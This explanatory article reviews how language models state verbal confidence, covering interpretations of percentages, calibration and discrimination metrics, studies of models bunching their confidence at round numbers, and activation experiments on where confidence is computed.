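# How AI systems represent and report confidence: discrete bands and calibrated probabilities

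## What a stated confidence of 50, 95 or 99 percent can mean

Users can ask a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to include a confidence level with its answer, as a number or a phrase. Researchers call this stated confidence, or verbalized confidence. It adds one line to the output and works even when the user cannot see inside the model. People use it to decide which answers to check, and software uses it to decide when to withhold an answer or send the question to a different model.

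Suppose a user asks a model when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, and the model replies "1494" and adds "95 percent". The answer is right, but the 95 could mean at least four things, and each would lead the user to expect something different from the model's other answers.

### Four readings of "95 percent"

Taken literally, a stated confidence of 95 percent is a point probability, meaning that the chance that 1494 is correct is 0.95 rather than 0.93 or 0.97. Most research starts from this reading. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) represents a response as a reasoning trace, an answer and a number between 0 and 1, and defines that number as the model's estimated probability that the answer is correct.

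A stated 95 percent could also mean "at least 95 percent". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale of this kind for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. On this scale, "very likely" covers 90 to 100 percent, "extremely likely" 95 to 100 and "virtually certain" 99 to 100, so all three terms apply to an outcome with a probability of 99.5 percent. Ordinary number words can be read the same way. *When eleven does not equal 11* (2022) describes a classical view in linguistics on which "eleven candidates" literally means eleven or more, and listeners infer that there are no more than eleven.

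Listeners take "at least 1.5 degrees" to mean a rise fairly close to 1.5, although the phrase literally covers any larger rise. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) points out that the rules of conversation suggest this reading, because a speaker with a much larger rise in mind would have named a higher minimum. By the same logic, if a model could have written 99 but wrote 95, "at least 95" means roughly 95 to 99.

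Some scales define each phrase as a range of probabilities. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US intelligence agencies, defines "almost certain" as 95–99 percent, "very likely" as 80–95 percent and "roughly even chance" as 45–55 percent. A single number can also stand for a range. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* discusses experts who say "about 80% certain" when their actual judgement is "66–90% certain". It advises against this because listeners imagine different ranges around the 80.

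Finally, "95 percent" may be just a phrase that tends to follow confident-sounding answers in text. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) compared how often different percentages occur in different kinds of writing. It found that 100 percent was very common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people professing total certainty, while 50 percent was much more common in books, Reddit comments and legal contracts than in scientific papers. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, concludes that a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. The measurements described below mostly find a weak relation between stated confidence and correctness, whereas that conclusion, taken literally, implies there is none.

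Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that models favour a few round numbers. People also treat multiples of five as approximations. Ulmer and colleagues note that a speaker may call 52 "50" without misleading anyone, while calling 50 "52" suggests a precision that is not there. A model's round 95 could therefore be a habit or a sensible label for a range, and its roundness does not settle which.

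The readings imply different results over many answers. If a model marks 1,000 answers 95 percent and the number is an accurate point probability, about 950 are correct. If the number labels the range from 95 to 99 percent, and the true probabilities are spread evenly across it, about 970 are correct, and the extra 20 don't make the label wrong. If the model gives the number purely out of habit, almost any count is possible. Counting alone cannot identify the reading, because 970 correct answers could also come from a model whose point estimates are slightly too low.

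People use "fifty-fifty" both for a coin toss and for having no idea. Mastrandrea and colleagues told climate authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. On a test with four options, a blind guess is right 25 percent of the time, so a stated confidence of 50 percent that means "no idea" is double the actual chance of being right. Near the top of the scale, a small increase in confidence implies a much lower error rate, falling from 1 in 20 at 95 percent to 1 in 100 at 99 percent.

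### The confidence level of a statistical interval

Many readers first met "95 percent confidence" in statistics, where it means something else. Suppose a researcher measures a sample of people and reports with 95 percent confidence that the average height in the population is between 168 and 172 centimetres. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition of a 95 percent confidence interval as one produced by a procedure whose intervals contain the true value 95 percent of the time over repeated samples. The 95 percent is therefore not the probability that the true average lies between 168 and 172 centimetres.

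Morey and colleagues show that a procedure's confidence level can differ from the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. Their deliberately silly example estimates an average from two observations. If the first is larger than the second, the procedure reports an interval that contains every number; otherwise it reports an empty interval. Half of all such intervals contain the true value, so this is a valid 50 percent confidence procedure. Yet anyone who looks at a particular interval knows whether it contains the true value. Neyman himself asked whether the stated percentage is the probability that a given interval contains the true value, and answered "obviously in the negative".

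Statisticians can compute an interval, called a Bayesian credible interval, that has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that this requires a further assumption, a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values were before the data came in. The 95 percent in a credible interval is much closer to what a user wants a model's 95 percent to mean.

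The figures 95 and 99 percent became familiar largely because they were convenient. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended a cut-off of 0.05, or 1 in 20, for judging whether a result was significant. *Null hypothesis significance testing* quotes his reason, which was that the cut-off falls at 1.96 standard deviations on the normal curve, "or nearly 2". Fisher mainly used 0.05 and 0.01, the complements of 95 and 99 percent. According to *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies*, they suited a time when computers were rare and researchers looked up critical values in tables. As a result, the text that models train on probably contains many 95s and 99s, most of which describe procedures rather than beliefs.

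### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. Software picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces a confidence number the same way. After the word "Confidence:" it might assign probability 0.6 to "95", 0.25 to "90" and 0.1 to "99" (some models write the 9 and the 5 as separate tokens). The 0.6 is the chance that the model writes 95, which need not be related to the chance that its answer is right. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the model writes the number last, so the number depends on the reasoning and answer already written.

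Token probabilities also give a confidence figure directly, without any request for a number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the formula for an answer y of T tokens to a question x:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.72. Longer answers get lower values because more probabilities are multiplied together, so researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. Here that gives √0.72, or about 0.85. The figure is easy to interpret on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, but not on open questions, where the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example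 of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording takes a share of the probability, so none of the shares is the model's confidence in Paris.

Repeated sampling avoids this problem. Nakkiran and colleagues have a model answer the same question many times, use a second model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and take the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence. If 14 of 20 replies reduce to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7, but measuring it takes 20 runs instead of one.

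A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers fit the probe to activations recorded for many answers whose correctness they know. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the activations contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, along a direction almost perpendicular to the one for stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. So a model can have usable information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect.

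Stated confidence is the only one of these figures that an ordinary user sees. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the figures are not interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

### Measuring a confidence figure

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a paper on how people judge their own performance, describes a shy person who rates every answer "low confidence". These ratings reflect the person's shyness and don't help identify the mistakes.

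A made-up example illustrates all the usual measures. A model answers 100 questions. It states 95 percent confidence in 60 answers, of which 51 are correct, and 50 percent confidence in the other 40, of which 22 are correct. Its hit rates are therefore 85 percent at the higher level and 55 percent at the lower, and it gets 73 of the 100 questions right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and hit rate, weighted by the size of each group. The gaps here are 10 points and 5 points, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. The squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025 for a correct answer marked 95 percent, 0.95² = 0.9025 for a wrong one, and 0.25 for any answer marked 50 percent. The average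 over the 100 answers is 0.1825. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it actually holds.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. To draw the curve, Fleming and Lau treat each confidence level in turn as a cut-off and plot the share of correct answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. In the example, 70 percent of the correct answers and 33 percent of the wrong ones meet a cut-off of 95, which gives an AUROC of 0.68. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

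If the model instead replaces its two confidence levels with 73 percent, its average accuracy, for every answer, its ECE is zero. But its AUROC falls to 0.5 because correct and wrong answers have the same confidence. A third option is to keep the two groups and correct their labels to 85 and 55 percent.

| Labels on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 and 50 | 0.08 | 0.1825 | 0.68 |
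| 73 on every answer | 0 | 0.1971 | 0.50 |
| 85 and 55 | 0 | 0.1755 | 0.68 |

The constant 73 has a better ECE than the original labels, though it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The original labels have the better (lower) Brier score. Splitting the answers into groups with different hit rates lowers the score from 0.1971 to 0.1755, a difference that statisticians call resolution. Putting the wrong numbers on those groups raises it by 0.0070, to 0.1825. A statistical confidence procedure resembles the constant model because it attaches the same 95 to every interval, and the 95 is right over many intervals.

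Real models show the same split between the measures. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement among samples and 0.037 for an internal signal. These differences are too small to tell apart, and the figures came from partly different questions, but sample agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) relabelled four models' stated confidence levels to fit their hit rates on separate questions. ECE fell from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Discrimination was already poor, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, and relabelling that keeps the levels in order cannot raise it. In the extreme case, a model puts nearly every answer at the top of the scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation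 in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that the information about which answers are weaker is then lost before any correction starts.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) raises doubt about reading a stated confidence as the probability that an answer is correct. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, then chose in a separate step whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models that did not reason at length before answering, ratings on a scale of labelled classes predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Token probabilities mostly showed no such gap. A written "95" may partly express readiness to stand by an answer, which is related to correctness but distinct from it.

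The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They express the probability on a different scale and don't measure how good the estimate is. On this scale, 50 percent is 0, 95 percent is 2.94 and 99 percent is 4.60. Going from 50 to 55 percent is a step of 0.20, while going from 95 to 99 percent is a step of 1.65. A few percentage points near 100 cover a wide range of log-odds, so it matters more there which confidence levels a model can report.

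### Three separate questions

Research on stated confidence has to keep several questions separate. One is whether confidence in a model's activations is finely graded or already falls into one of a small set of levels, or bands, such as 50, 95 and 99, before the model writes anything. The bunching of written answers at round numbers doesn't settle this, because a graded quantity could easily be rounded when the model writes its answer. Another, more practical question is how often a particular model is right when it writes 95 on a particular kind of question, which can be answered without knowing how the model represents confidence internally.

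It is unclear whether doubt about a model's reasoning should change the percentage it states. Answer confidence is the probability that the final answer is correct, and reasoning confidence is the probability that the steps leading to it are sound. The two can differ, since a model may make two errors that cancel and still reach the right total. Institutions that report expert judgement use two scales for a similar problem. ODNI has analysts give the likelihood of an event and, separately, their confidence in the basis for that judgement, and forbids them to combine the two in one sentence. Mastrandrea and colleagues likewise rate confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", according to the evidence and the agreement among experts, and say that readers should not interpret those words as probabilities. But they link the two scales by telling authors to give a probability for an outcome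 only when their confidence is high or very high. A model that has to write a single percentage can express doubt about its reasoning only by changing that percentage.

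## Counts of model answers: which confidence levels models state

The simplest way to find out which confidence levels a model uses is to ask it thousands of questions and count how often it gives each level. Dai and Wang did this with six models, including GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. Their prompt asked for an answer, then a confidence rating as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The questions came from three public tests: 1,000 from MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects; 1,319 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K; and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models ran at temperature 0, so they always wrote the most probable next token.

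| Model | Commonest value | Share of responses | Hit rate at that value | Share of top three values | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

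Averaged over the three tests, each model used between 15 and 28 of the scale's 101 values. On a single test, the count ranged from 13 (Qwen3-30B on GSM8K) to 30 (Maverick on MMLU). Between 89 and 97 percent of responses were multiples of five.

The confidence value each model stated most often was also too high, by 10 points for GPT-5.2 and 29 for Qwen3-30B. Gemini got 78 percent of all the questions right and 79 percent of those it marked 100, so a user could learn almost nothing from a 100 beyond the model's average accuracy.

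Some of the paper's summary figures conflict with these counts. It reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, but the shares and hit rates in the table imply that about 65 percent of Gemini's wrong answers carried a 100. A correct answer can at best tie with those, which caps the AUROC at about 0.57, or 0.64 on the most favourable of the three tests. The reported entropy for GPT-5.2, a measure of how widely responses spread over the values, is also too low. If the most common value has 42.1 percent of the responses, no other value can have more, so the entropy must be at least 1.47 bits, but the paper gives 1.42. GPT-5.2's 78 percent on grade-school maths also looks low.

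Errors of this size are too small to explain the bunching, which also appears in other counts. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, 13,121 of 15,000 responses on a 0–100 scale were 90 or higher. The finer comparisons between scales, discussed below, are less certain.

### Few values leave few cut-offs

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, studied a simpler task, sorting texts into categories. On SST-2, where the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its responses were exactly 95. Across four datasets it never used more than 12 values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly, and reasoning before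 answering did not spread out either model's values.

A user who accepts confident answers and sends the rest to a person can set the cut-off only at the confidence values the model states. On SST-2, one cut-off rejected 23.6 percent of the answers and left the remainder 97.9 percent correct. A user who needed 98 percent accuracy had to move to the next cut-off, which rejected 39.7 percent.

Sparse values can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy on the accepted answers against the share rejected and report the area under this curve (AUARC). A method with few cut-offs gives only a few points, so researchers have to interpolate between them. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next cut-off.

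A method that gives every answer the same confidence cannot identify any mistakes, but it can still score well. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, the user can accept every answer, for 70 percent accuracy, or reject every answer, which counts as 100 percent by convention. A straight line between those two points gives an area of 0.85, while the stepwise area is 0.70.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same inflation in real comparisons. These are their averages for Qwen3-32B, with ranks in brackets:

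| Source of the confidence figure | Linear AUARC | Stepwise AUARC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence, after asking for two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Stated confidence averaged over four samples | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token probability of the category | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

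Agreement among samples fell from first place to last because four samples can agree in only a few ways. Token probabilities vary continuously, so their score did not change. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation. The alternative seems hard to justify, since it gives methods credit for cut-offs that nobody can use. They also obtain finer values by averaging over the probabilities of the digits, a method covered below with other ways of correcting stated confidence.

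### Odd ranges and raised lower bounds

If a model wrote 95 because it had estimated 95 percent, it should write a different number when the scale changes. Dai and Wang tested this with unusual scales, always labelling the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as certainty.

On ranges of 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79, multiples of five still made up between 69 and 83 percent of responses, although they are only about a fifth of the available numbers. The narrow range 3–38 contains seven multiples of five, which made up 58 to 68 percent of responses. Between 9 and 21 percent of responses on that range fell clearly outside it, compared with almost none on 0–100. Replacing 0–100 with 0–97 made little difference, though discrimination fell slightly in all six models. Dai and Wang suggest that 100 is an especially strong anchor.

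When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the models' answers stayed near the top. A model that understands that 60 means "no confidence at all" should spread its answers over the whole range from 60 to 100. The middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's responses covered about 12 points on the ordinary scale and about 3 on the 60–100 scale. For Qwen3-30B, the spread shrank from about 8 points to little more than 1.

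So the models adjusted only partly to a new scale. They mostly stayed within the stated limits but still gave the same kinds of numbers.

### The reported gain from a 0–20 scale

Dai and Wang also compared scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100, and recommend 0–20. They base this mainly on meta-d′, a measure from psychology that Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced in 2012.

The ordinary d′ measures how well someone performs a task with two options. Suppose a person has to say whether a faint pattern appeared on the left or the right. They say "left" on 84 percent of the trials where it was on the left, and on 16 percent of those where it was on the right. With z as the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve,

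d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 2

The calculation of d′ does not use confidence. Meta-d′ measures how informative the person's confidence is, on the same scale. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed pattern of high and low confidence on correct and wrong answers. If a person's d′ is 2 and their meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.75, meaning that some of the information behind their choices did not reach their confidence ratings. The ratio allows a fair comparison between people, or models, that differ in how good they are at the task.

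The formulas in Dai and Wang's paper are different. They first rescale every stated confidence to run from 0 to 1, and then define both quantities as

z(share of correct answers with confidence above t) − z(share of wrong answers with confidence above t)

The cut-off t for meta-d′ is 0.9 or 0.95. For d′ it is "the model's own Type-1 decision criterion", for which the paper gives no number. Both quantities therefore come from stated confidence, and neither measures skill at the task. If the two cut-offs were equal, the ratio would be 1 for every model. A d′ in the usual sense is also hard to define for GSM8K, where the model writes a number instead of choosing between two options. However, the paper mentions a step from the standard fitting procedure, so its code may differ from its formulas.

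The reported numbers give some reason to worry about whether d′ measured skill. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so a d′ that measured skill should have barely changed. Dividing meta-d′ by the reported ratio recovers the d′ used to compute that ratio, which for Maverick is about 2.01 on the 0–100 scale and 1.94 on the 0–20 scale. Maverick's ratio rose from 0.82 on the 0–100 scale to 0.89 on the 0–20 scale, but it would have risen only to 0.86 if d′ had stayed at 2.01.

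The gain from using a 0–20 scale instead of a 0–100 scale appears consistent but small. All six models did better on 0–20, as did Llama-3-8B, an older model added for this comparison. The ratio rose by 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.08 for Llama-3-8B. The average over the seven models rose from 0.76 (95 percent interval 0.72–0.80) to 0.82 (0.78–0.86). On MMLU, the gain for GPT-5.2 and Maverick was the same at higher temperatures, and GPT-5.2's gain also persisted when the prompt changed.

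Nearly all of the apparent improvement in GPT-5.2's calibration on MMLU depended on how answers were grouped. With ten confidence ranges of equal width, ECE fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. Most of those ranges are nearly empty when a model uses so few values. When Dai and Wang instead put equal numbers of answers into each group, ECE fell only from 0.051 to 0.048.

The fixed cut-offs also treat the scales unequally. On 0–5 and 0–10, only the top value lies above 0.9, so a 9 out of 10 counts as low confidence. This may partly explain why the short scales did poorly. The cut-offs may also partly explain why results got worse when the lower bound was raised, with GPT-5.2's ratio falling from 0.92 on 0–100 to 0.69 on 60–100. A 95 on the 60–100 scale converts to 0.875, so if a model kept writing 95, those answers would move from above the 0.9 cut-off to below it.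 Measuring AUROC on each scale would avoid the problem.

It is also unclear why the 0–20 scale should help. Each step equals five points on the 0–100 scale, so it offers exactly the levels that GPT-5.2 already used for 94 percent of its responses. But the model spread its answers over those levels differently. On MMLU, 61 percent of its responses on the 0–20 scale were still multiples of five, which now stood for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. The model seems to have kept its preference for round numbers even though they now meant different probabilities.

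*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on probability problems with known answers. With shorter response scales, the models copied fewer numbers from the question, but their estimates were further from the correct probability. This does not refute the 0–20 result, because working out a probability from given figures is a different task from judging one's own answer. But it is risky to assume from that result that shorter scales are better in general.

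### Newer models

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer the newest models, but no counts of distinct stated confidence values turned up for models released in the second half of 2026. A few recent studies do report what share of a model's answers falls in broad confidence ranges, and these shares differ greatly between developers.

The widest comparison is *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve models analysed decades of satellite data, answered questions about changes on the ground and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash stated 0.9 or more in 89 percent of its runs and was right in 85 percent of those. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 55 percent of its runs and was right in 98 percent of those. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 2 percent of its runs and was right in all of those.

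Opus 5.5 was too cautious. It stated confidence below 0.7 in 37 percent of its runs, and 79 percent of those answers were correct. Not all current models, then, crowd their answers at the top of the scale, although Zhang and colleagues did not report whether Opus 5.5's lower numbers were finely graded or bunched around a few values such as 0.7.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on questions about a folder of financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence between 90 and 100 on all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5, and was right on 83 percent. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated confidence in that range on 97 of its 123 answers, of which 95 percent were right, and between 80 and 89 on another 20, of which 65 percent were right. Actual accuracy may be somewhat higher, because an audit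 found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong for their wording.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved very differently in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), where six models read three short handwritten answers and matched each to the age and sex of its writer. Its average confidence was 62 percent, with a standard deviation of 13 points. When it saw the texts without any context, its average confidence of 64 percent was close to its accuracy of 63 percent. Yet across its answers, the more confident ones were not more likely to be correct. The model could lower its confidence for a harder kind of task without being able to tell which of its answers were wrong. The study used only three texts, so this result is only suggestive.

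### Why the values bunch

Models use few distinct confidence values, and those values are usually high. Both patterns need explaining, and an explanation of one may not explain the other.

Dai and Wang attribute the bunching to training text, in which some numbers appear much more often than others. As evidence, they examined the token probabilities of Maverick and Qwen3-235B on MMLU at the point where each model writes its confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five had 92 percent of the probability in Maverick and 94 percent in Qwen3-235B. On the 0–20 scale, they had 67 and 70 percent.

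The probabilities in this analysis show that the models' runner-up answers are mostly round numbers too. Answers at temperature 0 could not show this on their own, because at that setting a model writes only its top choice. At temperature 1, where less likely tokens have a real chance of being chosen, 88 percent of GPT-5.2's responses on MMLU were still multiples of five.

But Dai and Wang's analysis gives little evidence about what causes the pattern. Token probabilities produce the written number, so finding the same pattern in both adds little to finding it in one. Dai and Wang did not measure how often each number occurs in training text or test the effect of changing that frequency. The result is also consistent with a model that rounds a finely graded estimate.

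How often a number appears in text cannot alone explain which confidence levels models state. Small numbers are much more common than large ones, yet models asked for their confidence don't write 1 or 2. If frequency matters, it must be frequency in similar contexts, such as after the word "confidence". Context clearly has an effect, since GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 98 on financial documents and 62 on the handwritten texts. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a prompt's tone can raise stated confidence and that well-chosen examples in the prompt can stop the scores from collapsing onto one high value.

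A closely related explanation is that models trained on people's writing pick up the human habit of rounding to fives and tens. This fits the preference for multiples of five on odd ranges. It doesn't explain why three values cover most of the responses, because rounding to the nearest five leaves 21 levels available. It also doesn't explain the overconfidence, because such rounding moves a number by at most 2.5 points, and the values the models used most were 10 to 29 points too high. The eight values from Qwen3-32B also fit the explanation poorly, since they include 98 and leave out 80.

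Easy questions probably explain some of the crowding near the top. A model that is nearly always right should state high confidence nearly every time, and models do adjust their stated confidence to difficulty. All twelve models in the satellite study stated lower confidence on questions that required them to map changes from images, where their accuracy was also lower.

Easy questions don't fully explain the high numbers, because accuracy often falls below stated confidence. In Lee's study, DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88, with a standard deviation of only 5 points. Without context, it matched 23 percent of the texts correctly, while random guessing would get 33 percent. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7 percent of 1,000 trivia questions and got 57 percent of them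 right.

Post-training, which turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant, is a more likely explanation for the high values. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models. They showed each version an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer, asked for a percentage confidence in that option, and repeated this for the other three. Post-training raised the ECE in all six models. In Gemma 3 4B it rose from 0.46 to 0.71, close to the 0.75 that a model that always gave 100% would have, since only one option in four is correct.

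The post-trained models also stated confidence that was 18 percentage points higher, on average, when an answer appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user. This suggests that their stated confidence doesn't depend only on how likely the answer is to be correct.

The base models were already badly calibrated in this test, with an ECE of 0.17 to 0.52, so post-training cannot be the only cause of the high values. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration but did not count distinct values, so it is unclear whether base models bunch on a few values as much as their post-trained versions do. Further training does not always remove the bunching. Cacioli found that Gemma 3 4B wrote almost nothing but 5 and 95 after training on graded confidence targets. Counting the values that the base and post-trained versions of one model write on the same questions would show how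 much of the bunching comes from the original training text.

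## Experiments on model internals: graded or discrete confidence

A model's stated confidence may cluster at a few numbers because its activations represent only a few levels of confidence (discrete encoding) or because the model rounds a continuous signal when it writes (graded encoding).

### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a model only states its confidence as 50, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers record its activations for thousands of answers and place each answer on a line from low to high confidence. If the encoding is discrete, the answers should form three clumps with few between them, whereas a graded encoding should spread them continuously, provided the questions vary smoothly in difficulty. A test of only very easy and very hard questions would produce two clumps under either hypothesis.

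The hypotheses also predict different results from steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations and watch how the output changes. If confidence is encoded discretely, strengthening the vector should change nothing at first and then cause a jump to the next level. If the encoding is graded, every increase should slightly shift the activations and the probabilities of the candidate numbers.

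If a model writes only round numbers, its written confidence has to jump from 90 to 95 whether its internal confidence is graded or discrete. A jump is therefore evidence of discrete encoding only if it appears in the activations before the model writes the number.

Averages mislead in the opposite direction, by making discrete confidence look graded. For example, a model might be able to write only 50 or 95. If steering switches each of 100 answers from 50 to 95 at a different strength, and the switching points are evenly spread, the average rises in a straight line from 50 to 95. Halfway along, the average is 72.5, which the model never writes.

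A probe that predicts stated confidence well also does not show whether the model's internal confidence is graded or discrete. If confidence is spread evenly over a range and the model sorts it into three equal bands, the band alone accounts for 1 − 1/3², or 89 percent, of the variance. A linear probe could therefore score highly on activations that contain only three levels.

### How Gemma 3 27B produces a rating

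A model might compute its confidence only when it has to state it, or compute it earlier, while processing the answer, and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, compared these possibilities in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers.

The model first answered trivia questions. A second prompt then showed it each question and its answer, followed by a line break, a list of ten confidence classes and the word "Confidence:". The classes ran from "No chance" (0 to 10 percent) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100 percent). Activations at any position depend only on the text up to that position, and at the line break the prompt has not yet mentioned confidence. If the activations there influence the rating, the model computed something about its confidence before the request.

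To build a steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector reflected confidence rather than accuracy. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon after "Confidence", steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the token just before the answer.

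A second experiment used activation patching, which disrupts a model's computation and then restores part of it. The researchers replaced the model's representation of the answer with an average over other answers, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 25 alone recovered 24 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. Restoring them at the colon in late layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence, as expected, because the model computes its output directly from those activations.

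The line break might hold only the content of the answer, from which the model works out its confidence later. To test this, the researchers moved line-break activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer more than activations from another high-confidence answer did. Activations from a high-confidence answer also raised the ratings of low-confidence answers. If the effect came only from inserting another answer's content, it would have disturbed the ratings about equally whether that answer was low-confidence or high-confidence.

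The last experiment traced how confidence information reaches the rating. Researchers blocked attention, the mechanism that lets a model use information from earlier positions in the text, between chosen positions. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21 percent, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20 percent, in layers 22 to 28. So the model gathers confidence information from the answer tokens, stores it just after the answer and retrieves it when it writes a rating.

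Models can also store confidence information outside the line break. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information also travels through the hundred or more tokens of instructions between them. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering, overwriting the line break did not disrupt the ratings, and probes found confidence information throughout the later part of the reasoning text.

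### What the stored signal contains

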